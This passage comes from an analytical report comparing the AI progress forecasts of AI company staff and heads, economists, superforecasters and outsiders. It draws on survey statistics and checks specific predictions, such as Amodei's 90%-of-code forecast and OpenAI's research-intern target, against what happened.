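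Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave lab staff's answers extra weight when reporting results for the whole panel, which changed those results little. But their tests for differences between groups don't use the weights, and no weighting can recover the views of staff who declined.

The panel receives five or six questions each month. For some, panellists give a probability, such as the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by a given year. For others, they give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a quantity, such as the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A few questions need only a single estimate. The researchers set the resolution criteria (the rules for determining the right answer) in advance.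 They pay experts $2,000 for a full year and offer prizes for accuracy, so panellists have some reason to report what they believe.

### 32 differences in 408 comparisons

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 14 questions where it was clear which answers meant faster progress. Most of these questions asked about several dates or percentiles, which made 68 forecasts. Comparing all six pairs of the four groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. The two groups differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%). If all the groups held the same views, about 20 comparisons would be significant by chance.

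The researchers say this raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are unusually optimistic about fast progress. They add that splitting the panel into groups makes real differences harder to detect.

Finding 32 significant differences when chance alone would produce about 20 isn't good evidence that the groups differ, because the forecasts are correlated. Someone who gives a high FrontierMath score for 2027 will probably give a high one for 2030 too, so a chance difference between two groups tends to produce several significant results at once. Industry staff also appear in only 204 of the comparisons, while the other 204 are between other groups, such as economists and computer scientists. The total doesn't show how many of the 32 differences involve industry staff, or which group was more optimistic in each.

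A rough calculation shows how large a gap the tests could have missed. LEAP's measure of a gap is Cliff's delta. Pick one person at random from each of two groups. Delta is the chance that the first expects faster progress, minus the chance that the second does. Between the experts and the general public it averaged 0.16, which means that (ignoring ties) the expert expected faster progress in 58% of such pairs. If two groups of m and n people really hold the same views, the standard error of delta is about:

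√[(m + n + 1) ÷ (3 × m × n)]

With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups is 0.094. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.26, but only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap of 0.16.

Still, if industry staff had been 0.16 ahead of all three other groups on every forecast, about 80 of their 204 comparisons should have been significant, along with about 10 of the other comparisons by chance. The actual total was 32, so a large and consistent gap between industry staff and other experts looks unlikely. It is still possible, because the same few dozen people made all the industry forecasts, and an unusually cautious sample would have lowered all of them.

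This argument doesn't extend to the 20 people from the five leading companies. A test comparing them with the 263 panellists outside industry would need a delta of about 0.38 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. At that delta, the company employee would expect faster progress than the outsider in 69% of pairs. LEAP could therefore easily miss a moderate bias among the people most likely to have one.

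A more sensitive analysis would combine each panellist's forecasts into a single optimism score, compare the groups once, and report the gap with a confidence interval. Readers could then see how large a difference the data rule out, which they can't learn from a count of significant results.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's panellists also considered three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, it is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. The "moderate" one is in between.

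Murphy and colleagues reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. This figure came from asking what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Readers objected that this is a forecast of other people's opinions rather than a probability. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they thanked the institute for revising both the report and the post.

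The two quantities are related. Write p for the chance that the rapid scenario really is the best match, a for the share of panellists who would then choose it, and b for the share who would choose it even if it weren't. The share a forecaster should expect is:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% implies that p is about 16%. If a is 70% and b is 5%, the same answer implies that p is about 28%. Someone who is sure that progress will fall short of the rapid scenario could also answer 23% if she thinks nearly a quarter of the panel will be easily impressed.

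The wording also affects comparisons between groups, because it brings their answers closer together. An engineer who is privately confident of rapid progress should lower her answer if she expects the economists on the panel to be hard to convince. At least one other question, on AI's cognitive limitations, was also about what panellists would say. But most of the 14 questions were about outside facts, such as electricity use or the share of taxi rides in driverless cars, so the wording can't explain the general agreement.

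### Economic forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compared forecasts from similar groups, which they surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers and 69 economists. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours.

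Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario. The scenarios described what AI systems could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using them. The researchers mostly grouped industry staff and policy researchers together as "AI experts" for ease of presentation.

| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Median growth forecast, 2030 | Median growth forecast, 2050 | Median for 2050 if progress is rapid |
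|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry and policy | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth here means annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over five years. The growth figures for the public come from only 261 of the 401 people surveyed, because the researchers dropped inconsistent answers. This removed five people or fewer from each of the other groups.

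The AI experts' probability of rapid progress was only about two percentage points higher than the economists' and was lower than the public's. The groups' forecasts of growth in 2030 were also almost identical. They differed most on how fast the economy would grow by 2050 if AI progress were rapid. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while the economists' was 3.5%, which would take 20. The AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 7.0%, but this gap is the closest the survey comes to showing optimism among people who work on AI.

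That pattern suggests a more specific bias than general enthusiasm. People who work on AI may judge its technical progress much as others do, but overestimate how easily the rest of the economy will make use of it. The economists could equally be the ones who are wrong, if they rely too heavily on how slowly past technologies spread.

Because the 27 industry staff were pooled with 25 AI policy researchers, it is impossible to tell how much of this applies to company staff. The pooled average of 16.1% for rapid progress could mean that the policy researchers averaged 10% and the industry staff about 22%, well above every other group. It could also mean that the policy researchers averaged 20% and the industry staff about 12%, below every other group. Many AI policy researchers study the dangers of very capable systems, so they aren't an obvious stand-in for either developers or sceptics.

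LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026. Karger and colleagues compared the panel's answers with those from their own sample, again combining industry and policy staff into one group. On LEAP, the median probability of rapid progress was 23% for the combined group, 20% for economists and 15% for computer scientists. In their own sample, it was 15% for the combined group and 10% for economists.

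In both surveys, AI experts gave rapid progress a higher probability than economists did, by 3 and 5 points. But the median economist on LEAP gave it twice the probability that the median economist in the other survey did, and this 10-point difference is larger than the one between economists and AI experts in either survey. Timing may explain part of this difference, because LEAP's answers came at the end of the other survey's five-month run. Still, which economists answer seems to matter at least as much as whether the respondent is an economist or works on AI.

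The Forecasting Research Institute's own accounts of later LEAP surveys give results for experts as a whole, so they don't help compare industry staff with others. They do show that experts aren't always more optimistic than outsiders. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when a model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

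### The gap between company heads and the panel

The heads of AI companies had much shorter timelines. Murphy and colleagues collected their public statements from December 2024 to August 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
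- Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and "maybe all humans" by 2027 or 2028.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that something we could reasonably call AGI might arrive in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range.

Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years from August 2025 means 2030 to 2035, which is later than the 2026 to 2029 range that Murphy and colleagues give for the company heads. The heads' forecasts differ by several years, which an average would conceal.

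The panel's forecasts were much later. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Its definition required a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these conditional chances by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

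The definition is demanding, and panellists might take time to agree that a system had met it. This could explain a few years of the gap between their forecasts and Altman's or Amodei's, but probably not two decades.

Forecasts about jobs also differed. Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In 2025, the panel's median forecast was that the United States would have 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025, compared with 6.8% more if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the company heads' claims don't match the survey questions closely enough for a direct comparison.

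### Why company heads and industry staff might differ

LEAP's results fit the idea that incentives make insiders' public forecasts more optimistic. The survey rewarded industry staff for accuracy, and their forecasts were much the same as economists', while company leaders, who raise money for their firms, publicly named dates only a few years away. An older comparison by the research group AI Impacts found a similar but smaller gap, with the median date for human-level AI roughly a decade or less earlier in public statements than in surveys.

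Explanations other than incentives are possible. The company heads and the industry panellists are different people, mostly from different companies. People who found a company to build AGI presumably already expected it early, and might hold that view even if they had nothing to gain from it. Their staff may share it. Only 20 panellists came from the five leading companies, so their views would barely move the industry group's median.

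The comparison is also between a few prominent individuals and the middle of a large group whose opinions varied widely. A quarter of the experts on the panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Some panellists may well have expected progress to be as fast as Amodei did. People who expect major advances soon probably also have more reason to say so publicly, since predictions that they are decades away rarely make news.

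A fairer test would be to ask the head of a company and a random sample of its staff the same questions, with the same resolution criteria. If both gave early dates, selection or shared information would be a better explanation than the head's wish to impress investors. If only the head gave early dates, incentives would seem a more likely explanation, especially if the head gave a later date in private.

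None of these comparisons measures forecast error, since industry staff and economists can agree and both be wrong. The panel has already been too cautious at least once. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The panel's median is therefore not a neutral standard for judging how far the company heads exaggerate.

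### Who answers

All of these surveys rely on volunteers, and industry staff seem particularly hard to recruit. Karger and colleagues invited about 2,200 industry staff, before removing duplicates, and 30 (about 1.4%) completed the survey. They paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours, which may not attract busy, well-paid engineers. LEAP's surveys take less time, with a median of 44 minutes each, and got a better response, but staff of the leading labs were still under-represented.

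Self-selection could bias these surveys in either direction. Staff who expect AGI within two years may be too busy to spend a day forecasting GDP in 2050, or may think the question pointless, in which case the surveys would understate industry optimism. The surveys would overstate it if the staff most excited about AI are the most likely to take part. Some staff may also decline because they know unpublished results and can't easily forecast without using them. The surveys would then miss the people with the most inside information, and the remaining staff's forecasts would be closer to those of outsiders.

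Earlier surveys had similar problems. Most recruited people who had published at major AI conferences, regardless of employer. The largest one that Karger and colleagues cite had 2,778 respondents, whose median forecast for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks was 2047. Murphy and colleagues report that respondents to one of its predecessors had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that both traits were associated with earlier forecasts of human-level AI. That survey's estimates may therefore have been somewhat earlier than those of the researchers it was meant to represent.

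LEAP's researchers checked for one likely source of bias. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about advanced AI, made up 14% of the invitees but 28% of the respondents. Reducing their weight to match their share of the invitations made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall results. However, the researchers could adjust only for characteristics they could observe, and they could not observe how fast the non-respondents expect AI to advance.

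### Forecasts about one's own company

These surveys can reveal at most field-wide optimism, because neither LEAP nor Karger and colleagues asked staff to compare their own company with its rivals. LEAP's researchers could fairly easily ask everyone how likely each leading company is to have the top-scoring model on a given date. They could then compare the probabilities employees gave their own company with those everyone else gave it, much as FanGraphs did with fans' ratings of baseball players.

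Finding enough staff would be difficult. LEAP includes 20 employees of the five leading companies, an average of four per company. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting an average own-company bias of 5 points with 80% power would take about 125 employees, even if the outsiders' average were known exactly. Employees may also know that their company's next model is unusually good, so researchers would have to wait for the results to distinguish bias from inside knowledge.

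## Predictions by AI developers checked against what happened

The surveys show that the heads of AI companies expect faster progress than most experts do, but only outcomes can show whether they expect too much. Several of their predictions can now be checked. Famous misses are the easiest to collect, so a list made from memory would include many of them and few forecasts that came true without anyone noticing. In 2019, for example, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none.

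The table below lists forecasts about general-purpose AI made in 2024 or later by an AI developer or by someone who headed or worked for one. Each forecast had a deadline no later than September 2026, and there is public evidence about its outcome. Correct and incorrect forecasts had to meet the same criteria.

The rule doesn't make the sample representative. Half the entries also appear in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated predictions by insiders and outsiders. Taylor found that most of the forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results.

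None of the six forecasts specified who would judge it, so the table also lists the source of each verdict. The writer Cal Newport judged Sam Altman's forecast in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. Ryan Greenblatt judged Dario Amodei's first forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. Taylor judged Musk's. The other three verdicts, including the one on Amodei's second forecast, use figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

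| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict or figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Taylor |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | First AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Did not happen | Newport |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of the code | September 2025 | Missed, with about 50% of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025 | Redwood Research |
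| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Probably missed, with over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | 2025 | Models able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Met, at a 50% success rate | Anthropic, citing tests by METR |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |

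Four of the six forecasts were too optimistic, but six is far too few to measure a bias, and two of them come from the same answer in one interview. They can also only be evidence of field-wide bias, because nobody in the table compared their own company with its rivals. The individual cases are more informative than the count, because most of the verdicts depend on what the forecaster meant.

### The 90% forecast and whose code it covered

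In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing essentially all of the code, though programmers would still have to decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as covering all code produced anywhere. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests that he was at least reasoning from Anthropic's own experience. When he defended the forecast in an interview that autumn, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said that it was on many teams, but not uniformly.

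The available figures cover very different bodies of code. Those for January 2026 come from Fortune (2026).

| Code counted | Date of figure | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code | January 2026 | 100% | Cherny |
| The Claude Code product | January 2026 | About 90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | October 2025 | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Redwood Research |
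| All code at Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's code | April 2025 | About 30% | Satya Nadella, its chief executive |
| Python functions on GitHub by US programmers | Published January 2026 | About 29% | A study in *Science* |

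If Amodei meant all the world's code, he was badly wrong. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Nadella spoke only a month after the forecast and academic studies usually describe conditions some time before publication. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the forecast of 90% would still be too high even if Claude's estimate were far off.

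Greenblatt calls the Anthropic-only reading charitable, but it may not be the most charitable one. AI might write a larger share of the code at a company that builds routine websites than at one attempting something new. But Anthropic's engineers get their company's tools first and have good reason to use them.

Even at Anthropic, whether the forecast came true depends on which code counts. Programmers write many scripts that they run once and throw away, while merged code goes into a codebase that colleagues use or the company may deploy. Redwood Research estimated from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees that AI was writing about half the merged lines in October 2025. Greenblatt judges the forecast false because he thinks most people would take "the code" to mean roughly the merged code. If throwaway scripts count too, the forecast may have been about right.

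Anthropic published a more precise figure the following year. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, partly because the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by other software.

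The result could depend on whether the total includes lines generated by other software. Suppose Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, people wrote 9 and other software generated 9. Claude's share of all the lines is 82%, but its share of the lines written by either Claude or a person is 82 ÷ 91, or 90%. By May 2026, eight months after the forecast's deadline, Anthropic may therefore have reached 90% on one reasonable definition but not on another.

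### How large a miss it was

A miss of several months is large relative to a six-month forecast, though short in absolute terms. Greenblatt tries to measure the miss by converting Amodei's words into probabilities. If "three to six months" means a median of about four and a half months, Amodei was giving roughly a 35% chance that the prediction would not come true within six months.

Suppose a sceptic had given an 80% chance that it wouldn't happen. The sceptic's probability for what occurred was 0.80 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.3, times as high as Amodei's. Forecasters often express such ratios in bits, where one bit is a factor of two, so the sceptic would have won about 1.2 bits. Greenblatt, who had expected the forecast to fail, guesses that he would have won a little over one bit, which is a modest win. Even someone who had been certain of a miss would have gained only about 1.5 bits.

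Greenblatt's own estimate may also have been too early. He thought Anthropic would reach 90% on a reasonable definition 9 to 15 months after the original forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 leaves it unclear whether merged code reached 90% by the end of that period.

Critics became kinder over time. Taylor called the forecast false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction, a year after noting that it would likely prove amusing, and concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified. The deadline matters because a forecast of something that will happen fairly soon looks better the later it is checked.

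Taylor's complaint about counting lines is a good one, because AI makes code faster to write and people then produce more of it, including much that they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's work. If it takes 40% of her time and AI does nine tenths of it instantly, the same work still takes 64% as long as before, so she becomes about 1.6 times as productive. Greenblatt guessed that productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of the code.

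Anthropic's later figures suggest a larger gain but are inconclusive. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

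Greenblatt worries less that Amodei's forecast was wrong than about how Amodei defended it. Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was progressing quickly, and journalists repeated his words "absolutely true" without the qualification that followed. Greenblatt concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, though he trusts precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents. He also points out that people misquote Amodei, often dropping the "may" from his twelve-month forecast.

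### Agents joining the workforce

Altman's forecast for 2025 is so hedged that it is hard to say what would have made it false. In a blog post quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI thinks it knows how to build artificial general intelligence*, he wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as booking a trip.

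Newport says this didn't happen. Agents had become impressive at programming, but no comparable agents appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

A large survey supports him on the broader economy. *Firm Data on AI* covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms were using AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, they answered between November 2025 and January 2026, just as Altman's deadline passed.

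However, Altman had written only about the first agents, and one firm in ten could easily include them. The executives were also answering about AI in general and used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so some may have missed changes lower in their companies. At Anthropic, code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Altman's claim, taken literally, came true if a company that makes agents counts.

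The forecast was wrong to suggest that agents would soon be doing many kinds of office work. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples. A plausible explanation is that people at AI developers paid most attention to the programmers they work among, whom agents helped first.

Musk's forecast raises a similar problem of definition, because AI systems can surpass every human at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. Taylor therefore called the forecast only "mostly" false. About a year after making it, in 2025, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human at anything either that year or "next year for sure", which pushed his expected date back by about a year.

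### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

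The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Another AI system judged the outcomes, and the rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

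Human interns also need guidance, so frequent intervention doesn't refute the claim. But a stricter judge could have reached the opposite verdict from the same evidence by asking whether agents usually finish day-long tasks without help, since OpenAI's figures suggest that they don't.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. One researcher may run four agents at once and discard most of what they produce.

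OpenAI set this target, defined it, collected the evidence and announced the result. It had an interest in success, although it did publish the intervention rate, which it could have left out if it wanted to exaggerate. The prediction was also partly a plan, because OpenAI could move staff and computing power towards the goal. Nobody can do that for a forecast about the whole economy. Meeting the target on time is some evidence against the planning fallacy, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI's staff can predict progress they don't control.

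### Forecasts from scaling curves

Developers also make forecasts that are much easier to check. They train several small models, measure how performance improves with computing power, and extend the curve to a model they haven't finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such predictions for GPT-4.

One was the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

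loss = a × Cᵇ + c

C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power OpenAI used. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

The other was the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For this OpenAI used models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and a different curve:

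average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

Here α and k are positive constants. Under this formula, the left-hand side shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing power. As an invented example, suppose that for one problem the factor is 0.7 and the largest of the small models, which has a thousandth of the final model's computing power, passes 13.5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.135 is −2, so the left-hand side is 2. Three tenfold increases reduce it to 2 × 0.7³, or 0.69, which corresponds to a pass rate of 50%. A pass rate can therefore rise from unimpressive to useful along a smooth curve.

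The method had gaps. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to estimate a pass rate. GPT-4 also did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Hindsight neglect, another task, tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was good even though it lost. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

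Unlike the executives' predictions, these forecasts have a fixed test, a number and a record made before the result. But they leave out most of what the executives are asked about. A curve of this kind gives the score for a given amount of computing power, but not when a company will be able to afford that much or what the score is worth to an employer. Altman (2025) wrote in February that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, each tenfold increase in spending produces the same improvement, and the date of the next improvement depends as much on funding from investors as on the work of engineers.

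### Extending the trend in task length

Capability can also be plotted against time instead of computing power. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, that length was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. This length had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four.

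Schrittwieser's forecast of a full working day by mid-2026 fits that record. From an hour and a half in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 7 hours by mid-2026, and doubling every four months gives about 22. Anthropic's models passed eight hours months before the forecast date, so on this measure an insider's forecast was slightly too cautious.

But a 50% success rate is a low bar. A manager wouldn't say that an employee can do day-long assignments if she fails half of them. In the spring of 2026, AI models could not yet do eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate, and the experts and superforecasters surveyed expected that to take years. Schrittwieser's forecast doesn't specify a success rate, so whether it was correct depends on which rate the reader assumes.

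Anthropic has used the same trend to predict that in 2026 AI could become able to do tasks that take a person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. From 12 hours in March 2026, the faster doubling time gives about 57 hours (seven eight-hour working days) by the end of 2026 and about 460 hours (eleven working weeks) by the end of 2027. The slower one gives 29 hours (nearly four days) and 96 hours (more than two weeks). Anthropic's wording covers both, so its prediction could prove right even if the recent acceleration stops, and a correct prediction wouldn't show which doubling time was right.

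### Conceding a miss

Heads of AI developers sometimes admit that their predictions were off, though some concede more than others. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, and that he might not have predicted how quickly AI would become good at programming. An allowance of two years is generous for someone whose forecasts often run only two or three years ahead. It means that a system forecast for early 2027 could arrive in early 2029 and still count as roughly on time.

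Other admissions concern jobs. Newport reports that Altman said in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now talks of AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. An admission is most convincing when it hurts the speaker's interests, as telling investors that the next model will be disappointing would. These admissions are less convincing because the public welcomes hearing from an AI company that fewer people will lose their jobs. Neither man was saying that the models had improved more slowly than expected.

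Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry" and that it would be more accurate to speak of the decade of agents than the year of agents. A measure of how far forecasts missed would be more useful. The AI Futures Project, which is not an AI developer, has published one for its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts actual progress at about 65% of the pace the project predicted.

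### Forecasts that are still open

Many of the boldest predictions fall due between now and 2030. These are some of the clearer ones as of October 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Taylor |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Systems that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Taylor |
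| Anthropic | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Taylor |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Human-level performance on most or all professional tasks | February to August 2027 | Newport |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Robots that can do tasks in the real world ("may") | 2027 | Altman |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI |
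| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Taylor |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, able to do any remote work | 2027 to 2029, with 70–80% confidence | Council on Foreign Relations |

Anthropic and Amodei each forecast nearly the same AI system in 2025, but the company expected it sooner and was more confident. Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems within about two years. Amodei, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, allowed up to four years and a 20–30% chance that he was wrong. Anyone checking Anthropic's record in 2027 should decide beforehand which forecast to use.

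Altman also wrote in June 2025 that systems able to figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026. Anthropic has since described agents that designed and ran their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance, while two human researchers had closed 23%. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Altman and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a novel insight.

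OpenAI's March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher will raise the same difficulty as its research intern unless the company says beforehand what the system must do, how often it must succeed and who will check. Greenblatt similarly asks Anthropic to forecast, 3 to 12 months ahead, which engineering tasks AI will be able to do by itself. He worries that harsh verdicts on past predictions will discourage new ones, and says he will try to praise executives who make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

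## How forecasters outside the AI developers have done

A developer's forecast can be much too high and still be more accurate than outsiders' forecasts, if those are too low by a larger margin. In 2021, paid forecasters predicted that by 30 June 2022 the best AI model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score by that date was 50.3%. An employee of an AI developer who had predicted 85% would have been 34.7 percentage points too high, but still slightly closer than the paid forecasters, who were 37.6 points too low.

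In this section, outsiders are people who did not work for an AI developer when they made their forecasts, although some of the groups below include a few people who did.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose research group had created MATH, commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared them with the results. The forecasters had also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and the best model scored 68%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of their probability distributions. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on a video-recognition test and slightly slower on recognising images altered to fool the model.

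The size of the MATH error depended partly on luck. The record-breaking model came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%. If the model had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been about six points too high. But the forecasters hadn't expected a score of around 50% until 2025, so their forecast of that score was about three years too late either way.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety thought there was about a 75% chance that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026, even with four more years.

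Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had thought Hypermind's forecasts were aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it. None of this was a recorded forecast, so it's weak evidence.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was slightly above his median. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt thinks experts may have improved because they were now writing down numbers for a small reward, whereas the year before he had judged them by hallway conversations.

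### The 2022 tournament

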